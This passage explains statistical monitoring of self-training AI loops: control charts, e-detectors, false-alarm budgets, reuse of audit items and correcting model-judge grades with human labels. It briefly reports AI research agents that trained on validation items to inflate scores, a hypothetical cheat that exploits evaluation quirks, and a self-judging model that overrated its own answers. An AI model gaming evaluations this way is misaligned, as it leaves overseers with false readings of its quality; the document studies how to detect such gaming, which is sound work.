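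The average run length of a CUSUM or EWMA has no such simple formula, but it is easy to estimate by simulation. The operator draws the number of wrong answers for each round from a binomial distribution with 200 questions and a 10% error rate, updates the chart, and counts the rounds until it crosses a trial limit. The average count over several thousand runs estimates the average run length. If it is too short, the operator raises the limit and tries again.

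Real runs can replace the simulated ones. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) do this for a statistic that predicts whether an AI agent will fail at its task. They record the statistic's highest value in each successful run and set the limit near the top of those values. Keeping false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 successful runs. An operator of a self-training loop is unlikely to have that many, so simulation is more practical.

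Calculations for the example give these average delays, with every chart at its starting value when the drop begins:

| | Each round alone | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged at 90% | about 100 rounds | about 100 rounds | about 100 rounds |
| Sudden drop to 85% | 2.2 rounds (440 labels) | 2.0 rounds (400 labels) | 2.1 rounds (420 labels) |
| One point lost per round | 4.5 rounds (900 labels) | 4.2 rounds (840 labels) | 4.2 rounds (840 labels) |
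| Sudden drop to 88% | 12 rounds (2,400 labels) | 9 rounds (1,800 labels) | 6 rounds (1,200 labels) |

When the loop loses a point per round, the charts detect the decline only about a third of a round sooner on average, so the invented series overstated their advantage. The loss soon becomes large enough for a single audit to catch, provided that the audit compares the model with a fixed 90%. The charts help much more when the model drops slightly and then stays at the lower level.

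*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives a more extreme example, with charts tuned to smaller changes. The charts test for shifts in either direction in normally distributed measurements. After a lasting shift of half a standard deviation, a chart that tests each point alone takes 155 points on average to raise the alarm, while a CUSUM takes 38 and an EWMA takes 40. With 200 labels per round, half a standard deviation is about one percentage point of accuracy. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-point chart is fastest, taking 2.0 points on average, compared with 2.4 for the EWMA and 2.6 for the CUSUM. An operator can run a CUSUM and a single-round test side by side, though this produces some extra false alarms.

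The chapter also describes a head start for use after an alarm. An operator who has rolled the model back and restarted the loop, but isn't sure that this fixed the problem, can start the CUSUM halfway to its limit. In the chapter's example, this cuts the delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 points to 6.4, while the average number of points before a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430.

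All of this depends on the baseline being right. Suppose the model's accuracy was always 88%, but a lucky first audit of 200 labels put it at 90%, an error of about one standard error. The model never gets worse, so the last row of the table now gives the time to a false alarm. The CUSUM's average run length is 9 rounds instead of 100, and the EWMA's is 6. A wrong baseline also affects a single-round test, but a chart accumulates the error every round. It is therefore worth labelling a large baseline sample before starting a chart, or basing the chart on comparisons with the frozen version, which don't need an estimate of the old accuracy.

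### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, posed the problem that the theory of these charts still uses. Among alarm rules whose average run length without a change is at least some chosen value, the best rule has the smallest worst-case delay, which is the average delay when the time of the change and the data before it are least favorable. Lorden proved that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as the required run length grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal, and Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, gave a second proof.

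The result assumes independent observations, with known distributions before and after the change. In the example, accuracy would have to be exactly 90% until some moment and exactly 85% from then on. A gradual decline breaks that assumption, and so does a sudden drop of a different size. That is why the EWMA can detect a fall to 88% three rounds sooner than the CUSUM. A CUSUM with weights for 88% would detect that fall sooner but would be slower to detect a large drop. Optimality is therefore a good reason to use CUSUM when the operator has decided what size of drop matters, but it doesn't help in choosing that size.

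### E-detectors

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops a version that needs fewer assumptions, based on the betting tests described earlier. A single sceptic who starts betting in round 1 may have lost nearly everything by the time the model gets worse, so a new sceptic with a wealth of 1 joins before every round.

In the example, each wrong answer multiplies every sceptic's wealth by 1.5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.944. At 90% accuracy the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, and at any higher accuracy the sceptics lose on average. If L is the product of the multipliers for one round's labels, the total wealth M follows

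M_t = L_t × (M_(t−1) + 1)

The operator raises the alarm when the total reaches 100, which makes the average run length at least 100 rounds. While accuracy is at least 90%, no sceptic can expect to hold more than the 1 they started with. The expected total at the alarm is therefore at most the expected number of sceptics, which equals the expected number of rounds. Since the total at the alarm is at least 100, the expected number of rounds is also at least 100.

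The operator doesn't have to simulate anything, and the guarantee holds even if accuracy varies from round to round, as long as it doesn't fall below 90%. (Using the richest sceptic's wealth instead of the total gives the ordinary CUSUM without the logarithm.) The guarantee makes detection somewhat slower. In the invented series, the total is only 82 in round 5 and 612 in round 6, so the alarm comes in round 6, one round later than with the CUSUM and its simulated limit.

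If the size of the drop is unknown, the operator can run several e-detectors with different bets, say for drops of one, two and five points, and average them. The average has the same guarantee, but Shin and colleagues warn that the highest one generally does not. According to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the number of e-detectors the average needs depends on the alarm limit and on the gap between acceptable and unacceptable performance.

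Shin and colleagues tried the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose results varied too much for a standard statistical model. They looked for a rise in the team's average points difference from at most −1 to above 1, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games. The alarm went off in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

An e-detector can also use the discordant pairs from a comparison with the frozen version, with each sceptic staking half their wealth as before. This seems the safest choice for a self-training loop because it doesn't require knowing the model's accuracy or the size of the drop in advance, and harder questions don't make an unchanged model look worse.

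Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a similar way to turn their sequential test into a chart, starting a new copy of the test at every step and raising the alarm when any copy does. The restarts matter in a slow decline because a single copy tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which lags behind the current rate. After accuracy has fallen by one point per round for ten rounds, the average error rate is 15.5%, while the current version's is 20%.

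### False alarms over a whole run

Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). For 20 tests, the chance is 64%. An operator who rolls the model back at every alarm would therefore often discard good work.

Requiring a long average run length reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. If the average is 100 rounds before a false alarm, a ten-round run has about a 9% chance of one, and a loop that never ends will certainly have one. In return, the chart reacts to a decline as quickly in round 500 as in round 5.

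The operator can instead limit the chance of any false alarm in the whole run to, say, 5%. Dividing that equally among ten planned rounds allows each audit a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. The operator then raises the alarm at 33 wrong answers instead of 28, and the chance that one audit catches the five-point drop falls from 68% to 30%.

If nobody knows how many rounds there will be, the shares have to shrink so that their sum stays within the budget. Balachandran makes the share of round k proportional to 1/k². Applied to the example with a total of 5%, this gives 3% to the first round and 0.03% to the tenth:

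| Round | Alarm at | Chance of catching a drop to 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 wrong answers | 61% |
| 10 | 37 wrong answers | 10% |

Balachandran points out that the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the round number, but this assumes the operator can enlarge the audits. Restoring 80% power in round 10 would take about 700 labels, compared with about 250 for a single test at the 5% level. If the audit stays at 200 labels, the operator will miss more drops.

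The same choice exists for e-detectors. Shin and colleagues show that if the sceptics' starting wealth adds up to at most 1 over the whole future, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited too. Later sceptics then start with very little, so the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change.

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues compromised by allowing an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 steps. As old tests leave the window, their share of the error allowance can be used again. The researchers found that a guarantee with no time limit would make good updates too hard to approve. They suggested that experts could do a thorough review every few years, with automatic tests in between.

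An error budget makes it unlikely that any update passes after losing more than the tolerance. It doesn't stop bio-creep by itself, although Balachandran says the budget rules out bio-creep "in the family-wise sense". In the declining simulation by Feng and colleagues, no single step lost more than the tolerance, so even a test that never made an error would have let quality decline. Preventing this requires a tolerance for the total loss since a frozen version.

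For a loop with a fixed number of rounds, it is reasonable to divide one false-alarm budget among the rounds, because the operator can then state the risk of a false alarm for the whole project. For a loop that runs indefinitely, it is better to aim for a long average run length, meaning the average number of rounds before a false alarm. This works particularly well if an alarm leads to a larger audit before anyone rolls the model back, because a false alarm then means collecting a few hundred extra labels instead of discarding several rounds of training.

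## Can the audited items be used again in later rounds?

Every audit so far has drawn new items. An operator who has paid for 200 labels in round 1 might prefer to reuse the same 200 questions in round 2. If the auditors wrote down the correct answers, a computer can mark every later version without more human labelling. If the model answers in free text, people still have to judge the new version's answers, but they already have verdicts on the old version's, which halves the work of a paired comparison.

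The loop may adapt to those 200 items, so that the score on them stops reflecting accuracy on other questions. Reuse is reasonably safe if the loop never trains on the items and its only feedback from them is an occasional yes or no. For short answers, reuse also saves less work than one might expect, because a fresh audit that labels only disagreements already takes little labeling.

The worst case is a loop that trains on the audit items. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave AI research agents direct access to their validation items and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents had never seen, often because they had trained on the validation items. No statistical correction helps with this. In their other experiments, Bertran, Roth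 and Wu prevented it by keeping the items out of the agents' workspace.

### Three sources of error

Even if the items stay out of training, a loop that keeps whatever passes a test can end up keeping useless changes. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three reasons:

- **Choosing the best of several candidates.** If a round produces eight new versions, none better than the current one, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 34% if the results are independent.
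- **Testing many times.** False alarms add up over the rounds, as described earlier.
- **Adapting to earlier results.** Once the result of round 1 influences what the loop tries in round 2, the new version depends partly on the peculiarities of the 200 items. An ordinary test assumes that nobody chose the version with the help of the items.

Using fresh items removes only the error caused by adaptation. The other two errors occur however often the operator replaces the items, so the operator still has to divide an error budget among all the tests.

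*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates what happens when a loop reuses its items and applies no test. The loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. If the measurement errors are independent, it accepts 4.2 changes on average, and the score of a 90% accurate model on 200 items rises by about 5.3 points while its accuracy stays the same. Versions that answer the same questions have correlated errors, so the real rise is smaller. It is about 3.8 points if any two versions differ in correctness on 9% of items.

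If every comparison used fresh items, the score would not climb like this. But nearly half of the useless changes would still score better by luck, and the loop would keep them. The operator therefore needs a proper test whether the items are fresh or reused.

### How much a yes or no gives away

The theory of safe reuse began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) set out the counting argument behind most of the methods below. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible feedback histories, and so at most 2^k models that the analyst might test next. Each history determines its model without further reference to the items, so an ordinary test of that model is valid. Testing at level α/2^k therefore keeps the total chance of a false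 positive across all these models at or below α.

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a reusable holdout, which limits the feedback from the test items. If a result from the training data holds on those items, the method only confirms that it does. Otherwise, it gives a figure with added noise. The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards, releases a new, rounded score only when a submission beats the best one so far.

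Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, turned the counting argument into software. Each time a developer submits a new model, ease.ml/ci tests it against a condition such as "accuracy is above 80%" and returns a pass or fail. It also calculates in advance how many labels this takes. For 32 models, a margin of 5 points and 99.99% reliability, the requirements are:

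| Arrangement | Labels for 32 models |
|---|---|
| New items for every model | about 81,000 |
| Same items, developers see every pass or fail | 6,279 |
| Same items, developers see no results | 2,536 |

There are 2³² possible sequences of passes and fails, but the sample size depends only on the logarithm of that number, so allowing for all of them multiplies the number of labels needed by only about 2.5. Narrowing the margin to 1 point has a much larger effect, raising the number from 6,279 to about 157,000.

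Renggli and colleagues also describe a compromise that needs fewer labels. Developers see the results, but the system asks for new items as soon as a model passes. Until then, they have seen only failures, so only one history is possible at each step and the test needs no more labels than if they saw no results.

An operator of a self-training loop can reuse the same audited items each round if the loop continues unchanged until the first alarm and the items are then retired. Until that alarm, the loop produces exactly the versions it would have produced without an audit, so ten tests with a 0.5% false-alarm rate each keep the chance of any false alarm within 5%. In the running example, where both versions answer the same questions, this takes about 410 items for the whole run. To keep using the items after an alarm, the operator must account for 1,023 possible combinations of round and earlier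 alarm results over ten rounds, which raises the requirement to about 790 items.

### REUSE

Sun and colleagues extend the counting argument to loops that choose among several candidates. Their method, REUSE, uses the exact paired test to compare each candidate with the current version on a fixed set of items. The part of the loop that proposes changes receives only the identity of the candidate, if any, that REUSE has promoted to current version. It receives no scores or individual results.

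REUSE divides the error budget α over all the decision histories that could occur, but not equally. Early tests and histories with few promotions get more. Suppose there are K candidates per test, and p promotions have occurred before test t. Those promotions could have fallen in C(t − 1, p) different sets of earlier tests, where C counts the ways to choose p items from t − 1, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. The budget for each comparison is

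δ = α / [t(t + 1) · (p + 1)(p + 2) · C(t − 1, p) · K^(p+1)]

These budgets sum to at most α over all tests, histories and candidates. So with α = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a real improvement.

With n items, of which a share d are discordant, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

Δ = √(2d·ln(2/δ)/n)

Take one candidate per test and the running example's 9% discordance. At the first test, δ is 0.05/4, or 1.25%, and ln(2/δ) is 5.08. With 200 items, Δ is √(0.18 × 5.08/200), or 6.8 points. At the tenth test, after three promotions, δ has shrunk to about 0.00003% and the logarithm has tripled to 15.8. The same calculation for other cases gives:

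| | 200 items | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1, no promotions yet | 6.8 points | 2.1 points | 1.0 point |
| Test 10, after 3 promotions | impossible | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Test 200, after 6 promotions | impossible | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |

With 200 items, the candidate at test 10 would have to win at least 23 discordant pairs without losing any, but only about 18 pairs are discordant. An audit of the size in the running example is therefore too small for REUSE after the first few tests.

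Sun and colleagues prove that, for one class of threshold rules, the bar must rise on a similar scale to stop a determined cheat, even when the loop gets only a yes or no. Their cheat adds a random quirk to each small but real improvement. The quirk doesn't affect true accuracy, and the candidate passes only if the quirk happens to raise its score on the evaluation items, so each promotion reveals a quirk that does. Suppose the cheat has found nine such quirks, each worth two standard errors. A final candidate that applies all nine again scores about six standard errors better, with no real improvement. This is a worst case, because an ordinary self-training loop does not search for quirks in this way.

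### The REUSE experiment

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a loop that improves a small classifier for forest types. In each of 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter language model proposed up to eight changes to the classifier's settings. The researchers ran every promotion rule 30 times with evaluation sets of 2,000 items and 30 times with 10,000. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 further items that no rule could use. The table shows the total number of false promotions and the average final gain in accuracy:

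| Promotion rule | False, 2,000 items | Gain | False, 10,000 items | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 75 | 7.0 points | 71 | 7.2 points |
| Highest score wins, starting from one of the four best versions | 89 | 6.7 points | 59 | 6.9 points |
| Paired test at 5% each time | 4 | 6.5 points | 3 | 7.2 points |
| Paired test, 5% divided equally among all 1,600 comparisons | 0 | 2.4 points | 0 | 6.9 points |
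| REUSE | 0 | 7.0 points | 0 | 7.2 points |

The worst rule made 89 false promotions out of 429, or 20.7%, while REUSE made none out of 97 at the same size. (The 5% test is a fixed-sample stand-in for PACE, the betting method described earlier.)

This is good evidence for testing changes before keeping them. It is weaker evidence for counting decision histories, because the rule that divided 5% equally also made no false promotions, even though it ignores adaptation and its loop had access to the evaluation scores. That rule gained much less than REUSE with 2,000 items, but REUSE had an advantage because it screened candidates on a separate development set of 20,000 labelled examples and seldom used the evaluation set. In a follow-up with 2,000 items, REUSE used the evaluation set only about four times per run. A variant that used it in every round made one promotion per run instead of about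 three.

An operator who pays people for every label probably won't have 20,000 spare examples for screening, and even the smaller evaluation set is ten times the size of the audit in the running example. The false promotions also did little lasting harm here. Promoting the highest scorer gave the same final gain as REUSE, and the reused set of 2,000 items overstated that gain by only 0.4 points.

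### Milder than the theory allows

Machine-learning researchers have reused public test sets for years, and the damage they have measured is mostly small. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants see their score on one part of the test data after each submission, while a hidden part decides the winner. The two scores agreed closely, and any overfitting among the top submissions was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks. Accuracy was lower on the new images, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order, and gains on the old sets carried over to the new ones.

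Bertran and colleagues found the same with AI research agents, as long as the agents couldn't see the validation items. They attribute this to successful strategies being short. A fresh agent could usually match the original's performance from a 32-token description of what it had done, which leaves little room for details of particular test items. On all eight datasets, agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did as well as agents that saw full scores.

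There are exceptions, where good results on reused tasks did not fully carry over to new ones. *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* (2026) reports on a loop that rewrites an agent's instructions and normally keeps a change only if it helps on held-out tasks. Without that rule, the agent scored 100% on the tasks it had evolved on and 33 points lower on the test. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA, a method for tuning agents, did well on a fixed first set of tasks, but its changes helped only weakly on new tasks or even hurt performance.

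The size of the audit set also matters. One of the few Kaggle competitions with a substantial gap had a public test set of only 90 items, and another had about 4,000 items that came from seven people. The reassuring results mostly come from sets with thousands of items, so they don't show that reusing 200 is safe. The theoretical guarantee is also weak at that size. For 50 submissions and 5,000 items, the basic bound that Bertran and colleagues use limits the error to 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. With 200 items, the same formula gives about 12 and 23 points.

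A self-training loop, though, also involves few decisions. Ten rounds of "continue" or "roll back" reveal at most ten bits about the audit items, and the training itself optimises a different signal. The more likely danger is that somebody adds the audit items to the training data, or looks through the failures and writes new training questions to fix them.

### What self-improvement studies do

Chen and colleagues checked how often researchers take such precautions. They searched for papers on "recursive self-improvement" up to October 2026 and found 90 studies that apply the term to their own system and test it. Of these, 54 (60%) evaluated the result on tasks they had not used for selection. Another 14 used their evaluation tasks for selection as well, for example to pick the best checkpoint. The rest separated the two only partly, didn't say, or reported no separate evaluation. Only 17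 of the 90 (19%) had a promotion rule that allows for noise, and 46 (51%) reported any uncertainty for their main result.

The 60% is probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the coding. On a random sample of studies, it disagreed with a human coder 177 times, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of those cases. Among the 22 studies in that sample that call their own system self-improving, only 45% used tasks that had played no part in selection. The search also favours very recent papers that use one particular phrase. But in a comparison group of 20 better-known works on self-improvement, none had a promotion rule that allows for noise.

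### Fresh, sealed or rotating items

An operator can draw new items for every audit, keep one sealed set for the whole run, or replace part of the set each round (a rotating panel), as many labour-force surveys do with households. How much each option costs depends mostly on whether a computer can match the model's answers to an answer key.

Suppose the operator runs ten rounds, compares each version with the one before, and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm and 80% power to catch the five-point drop. Each audit then needs about 410 items. People label only the 12% of items on which the versions disagree if the answers are short, but with free text they judge both versions' answers to every item, except any they have already judged. The operator replaces a quarter of the panel's items each round. With either the sealed set or the panel, the operator retires all the items at the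 first alarm.

| Design | Human verdicts, short answers | Human verdicts, free text |
|---|---|---|
| All fresh | about 490 | about 8,200 |
| Rotating panel | at most 490 | about 5,400 |
| Sealed set | at most 410 | about 4,500 |

For short answers, fresh items are the best choice, since they require at most a few hundred extra labels over the whole run and nothing can leak from one round to the next. They still allow paired comparisons, because an old version of the model can answer the new questions at any time. A labour-force survey, by contrast, has to return to the same households to measure change accurately.

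For free text, a sealed set saves nearly half the work but has a weakness unrelated to adaptation. If the 410 items happen to include few of the questions on which training has made the model worse, every later audit will miss the degradation too. The control charts described earlier average out sampling error because each round uses new items. A sealed set repeats the same sampling error every round, so alarm limits simulated for fresh samples no longer give the intended false-alarm rate.

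A rotating panel costs about 20% more than a sealed set and reduces this problem, since each item stays for only four rounds. It also helps detect leaks. If the current version does clearly better on the old items than on the new ones, some of the old items have probably reached the training data. With about 100 new items and 300 old ones, a single round can reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more, but the operator can combine several rounds to detect smaller ones. Renggli and colleagues give retired items to the developers, and in a self-training loop these items can become training questions with checked answers.

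Sun and colleagues leave periodically refreshed sets to future work, so REUSE does not yet cover a panel whose results are used to steer the loop. The simpler rule still works, because new items drawn at random are as independent of the loop as the old ones. For free text, a rotating panel with that rule seems the best compromise, as long as the people who design the training never see items that are in use.

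## How far can a model judge reduce the human labelling?

Even with a rotating panel, auditing free text for ten rounds in the running example still takes about 5,400 human verdicts. A model judge, a model that grades answers in place of a person, could grade all the answers quickly, but it makes mistakes. An operator can correct for those mistakes with a small number of human labels. With this correction, a judge that is right about 90% of the time cuts the labelling roughly in half, while a judge no better than the model it grades usually saves much less.

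### Correcting the judge's grades

Suppose the judge grades 10,200 of the new version's answers, and people mark a random 200 of them. The judge accepts 92% of the 10,000 answers that people haven't marked. Of the other 200, it accepts 186 (93%), while people accept only 172 (86%). The judge's acceptance rate is therefore about 7 points too high, and subtracting 7 from 92 gives an estimated accuracy of 85% for the model.

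Statisticians call this a prediction-powered estimate. It is right on average however biased the judge is, because people label a random sample, so the judge's average error there differs from its average error elsewhere only by chance. The estimate can also be more precise than the human labels alone, which give 86% here. The judge accepted slightly more of the 200 labelled answers than of the rest, which suggests the sample was a little easier, and the estimate adjusts for that.

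Using the judge's scores without correction can produce misleading confidence intervals. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compared machine translation systems using 20 to 200 texts with human scores and 800 with only automatic ones. The 95% intervals based on uncorrected scores from GEMBA, a language-model judge, contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

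A weak judge can make the simple correction worse than having no judge, because its random mistakes add noise. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time, on right and wrong answers alike. If the model's accuracy is 85%, the corrected estimate has 41% more variance than the human labels alone. The solution is to give the judge's grades a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

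Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. With n human labels and a very large number of judged answers, the variance of the estimate is

(V_h − 2λC + λ²V_j) / n

where V_h is the variance of the human verdicts, V_j is the variance of the judge's, and C is the covariance between them. This is smallest at λ = C/V_j, where it equals

V_h·(1 − r²) / n

With the best λ, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the human's and the judge's verdicts. The number of labels an audit needs is proportional to the variance, so it shrinks by the same factor. For the judge that is right 80% of the time, this saves 22% of the labels.

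### The running example with a judge

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this rule into sample-size formulas for several designs. Applied to the five-point drop, it gives the following requirements:

| Correlation r | Labels, known baseline | Labels per version, separate samples | Shared questions, both versions marked | Drop that 200 labels detect, known baseline |
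|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 252 | 538 | 216 | 5.7 points |
| 0.5 | 189 | 403 | 162 | 4.9 points |
| 0.7 | 129 | 274 | 110 | 4.0 points |
| 0.9 | 48 | 102 | 41 | 2.4 points |

If a model is 85% accurate and the judge is equally reliable on its right and wrong answers, the judge must be right about 82% of the time to reach r = 0.5, about 90% for r = 0.7, and about 97% for r = 0.9.

The bottom row is too optimistic because only three or four of the 41 shared questions would be discordant pairs, far too few for the bell-curve approximation. In simulations with 20 labels and a very accurate judge, Chen, Guo and Li found that their formula overstated power by about 10%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that the usual test can raise too many false alarms in small samples, partly because it estimates λ from the same few labels. They suggest a permutation test instead, though it has less power and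 assumes symmetrical score differences. An operator who audits every round can also take λ from the previous round's labels, since the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance.

A judge can provide most of the possible reduction in labelling by grading about ten answers for each one that people label. If people label n answers and the judge grades another N, the number of labels needed falls by a fraction r² × N/(n + N), which approaches r² as N grows. With r = 0.7 and ten judged answers per label, the known-baseline audit needs about 140 labels, compared with 129 if the judge could grade an unlimited number. Chen, Guo and Li found that the gains level off at 10 to 20 judged items per label. Having too few items to judge can limit the reduction even when the judge is good. In their study of pancreas cells, a classifier with an r² of 0.98 cut the labels only from 785 to 306, because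 there were just 500 unlabelled cells.

Judges also help less when mistakes are rare. The judge that is right 90% of the time saves 48% of the labels when the model is 85% accurate but only 17% when the model is 97% accurate, because most of the answers the judge rejects are then right. In a medical example from Chen, Guo and Li, 1.8% of skin images showed melanoma. Their best classifier ranked images by risk fairly well but reduced the labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296.

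When two versions are compared on the same questions, r is the correlation between the human score differences and the judge's, as Gao, Sicilia and Shi show. It can be much lower than the correlation for single answers. If a judge is right 90% of the time and makes independent mistakes on the two versions' answers, r is 0.69 for single answers but only 0.49 for the differences. In the running example, that judge would reduce the free-text audit from 432 human verdicts to about 330. If the judge tends to make the same mistake on both answers to a question, those mistakes cancel and the audit can be smaller. A judge helps less with short answers that a computer can match, because labelling only the disagreements already reduces the audit to about 26 labels.

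The method used to correct the judge's errors also matters. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) used human labels to estimate how often a judge accepts right and wrong answers, then used those rates to infer the model's accuracy from the judge's overall acceptance rate. On MMLU-Pro, only six of the 56 combinations of judge and graded model needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, none did.

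Those results overstate the labelling that a prediction-powered audit needs. Choi and colleagues use the labels only to measure the judge's error rates, while the prediction-powered estimate also uses them as direct evidence of accuracy. For the judge that is right 90% of the time, their formula requires about 10% more labels than using no judge, whereas the tuned estimate requires 48% fewer.

The prediction-powered estimate also works when labelling can stop early. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) combine it with a confidence sequence whose guarantee doesn't require the judges to be unbiased or independent of one another. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, they needed about 870 human labels for an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for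 the best alternative. Their method also uses the judges to choose which items people label. SOLD, which Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) describe in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, does the same.

### The factor-of-two limit

A judge's rate of agreement with people is a poor guide to how many labels it saves. In the example, a judge that accepted every answer would agree with people 85% of the time but save no labels. One that rejected a random 15% of answers would also save none, even though it would have no bias.

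Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right, then r² is at most 0.5. Such a judge can save at most half the human labels, however many answers it grades. If grades are right-or-wrong and people label a random sample, no other unbiased method can do better.

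The reduction in labels is limited because the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. Suppose the model and the judge are each wrong 15% of the time. At best, the judge rejects every wrong answer, and its only mistakes are rejecting right ones. It then rejects 30% of the answers, and half of those are wrong. This gives an r² of 0.41, so the known-baseline audit needs 148 labels instead of 252. If a third of the judge's mistakes are accepting wrong answers, r² falls to 0.24.

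Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving in human labels for real models. On MMLU, no judge reached a factor of two except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama2-7B, and the saving was often far smaller. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, GPT-4 as a judge came close to a factor of two but never reached it. Judges did somewhat better when they gave probabilities instead of plain verdicts. Llama 3.1-405B then slightly exceeded a factor of two when grading a model about 5% less accurate than itself. These models are old now, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

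A more accurate judge can reduce the human labelling further. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the prediction-powered estimate can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could therefore, in principle, reduce the labelling by three-quarters. Such a judge is realistic when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as in the arithmetic puzzles described earlier. It is less realistic when the loop trains the best model its operator has, unless the operator can use a stronger model from elsewhere.

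### When the model grades itself

The limit is a best case when the loop's own model is the judge, because the model is likely to accept its own mistakes. If it calculates 17 × 24 as 308 instead of 408, it will probably accept 308 when grading.

Suppose the model, judging its own answers, accepts 98% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. By its uncorrected grades, accuracy would fall from 96.2% to 95.3% in the damaging round, so a five-point drop would look like less than one point. Human labels on a random sample remove this bias, provided the people don't make the same mistakes as the model, because wrongly accepted answers are as common in the sample, on average, as elsewhere. But the correlation r between the model's grades and the human labels is now only about 0.3, so using the judge reduces the known-baseline audit only from 252 labels to about 229.

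The operator has to measure the correction again in every round. Chen and colleagues, in their survey of self-improvement studies, cite a self-play experiment in which the model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. Suppose the judge overrated the old version by 7 points and overrates the new one by 12, because training has favoured answers that it scores highly. If the judge's score is unchanged, true accuracy has fallen by five points, and an operator who reused the old correction would miss the drop completely. Fiedler (2026) similarly warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that comparing models is more fragile than measuring one, because a correction that suits one model may not suit the other.

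### When the judge changes

A judge can also change between rounds, because its provider updates it, somebody edits its instructions, or the loop uses its latest model as the judge. This doesn't bias a prediction-powered audit if the same version of the judge grades all the audit's answers, labelled and unlabelled. But an operator who watches the judge's scores between human audits can't tell from a falling score alone whether the model got worse or the judge got stricter.

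Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates these causes with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already graded. The current judge regrades these answers at regular intervals. The answers and their human grades never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge. Li uses a betting test of the kind described earlier to check whether this gap moves in either direction.

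A separate main monitor watches the quality of new answers. A cheap judge scores all of them and a strong judge scores a sample, and the monitor treats the strong judge's scores as the truth. Only the anchors have human labels. The two monitors together give one of three verdicts:

- **None**, if neither raises an alarm.
- **Judge**, if the anchor monitor raises an alarm, unless the main monitor did so much earlier.
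- **System**, if the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchor monitor does not follow within a set number of items, called the guard window.

If both alarms go off within the window, Li attributes them to a change in the judge, even if the system has also got worse, because a changed judge makes the main alarm unreliable.

Li tested this on assistant replies from the HelpSteer2 dataset and summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each run contained 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The strong judge graded one of the 200 anchors, chosen at random, after every fifth item. In one test, Li replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored most qualities slightly higher. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and in 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and missed it in the other ten. It never attributed the change to the system,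 but the main monitor detects only falling scores, so a judge that gave higher scores was unlikely to trigger it.

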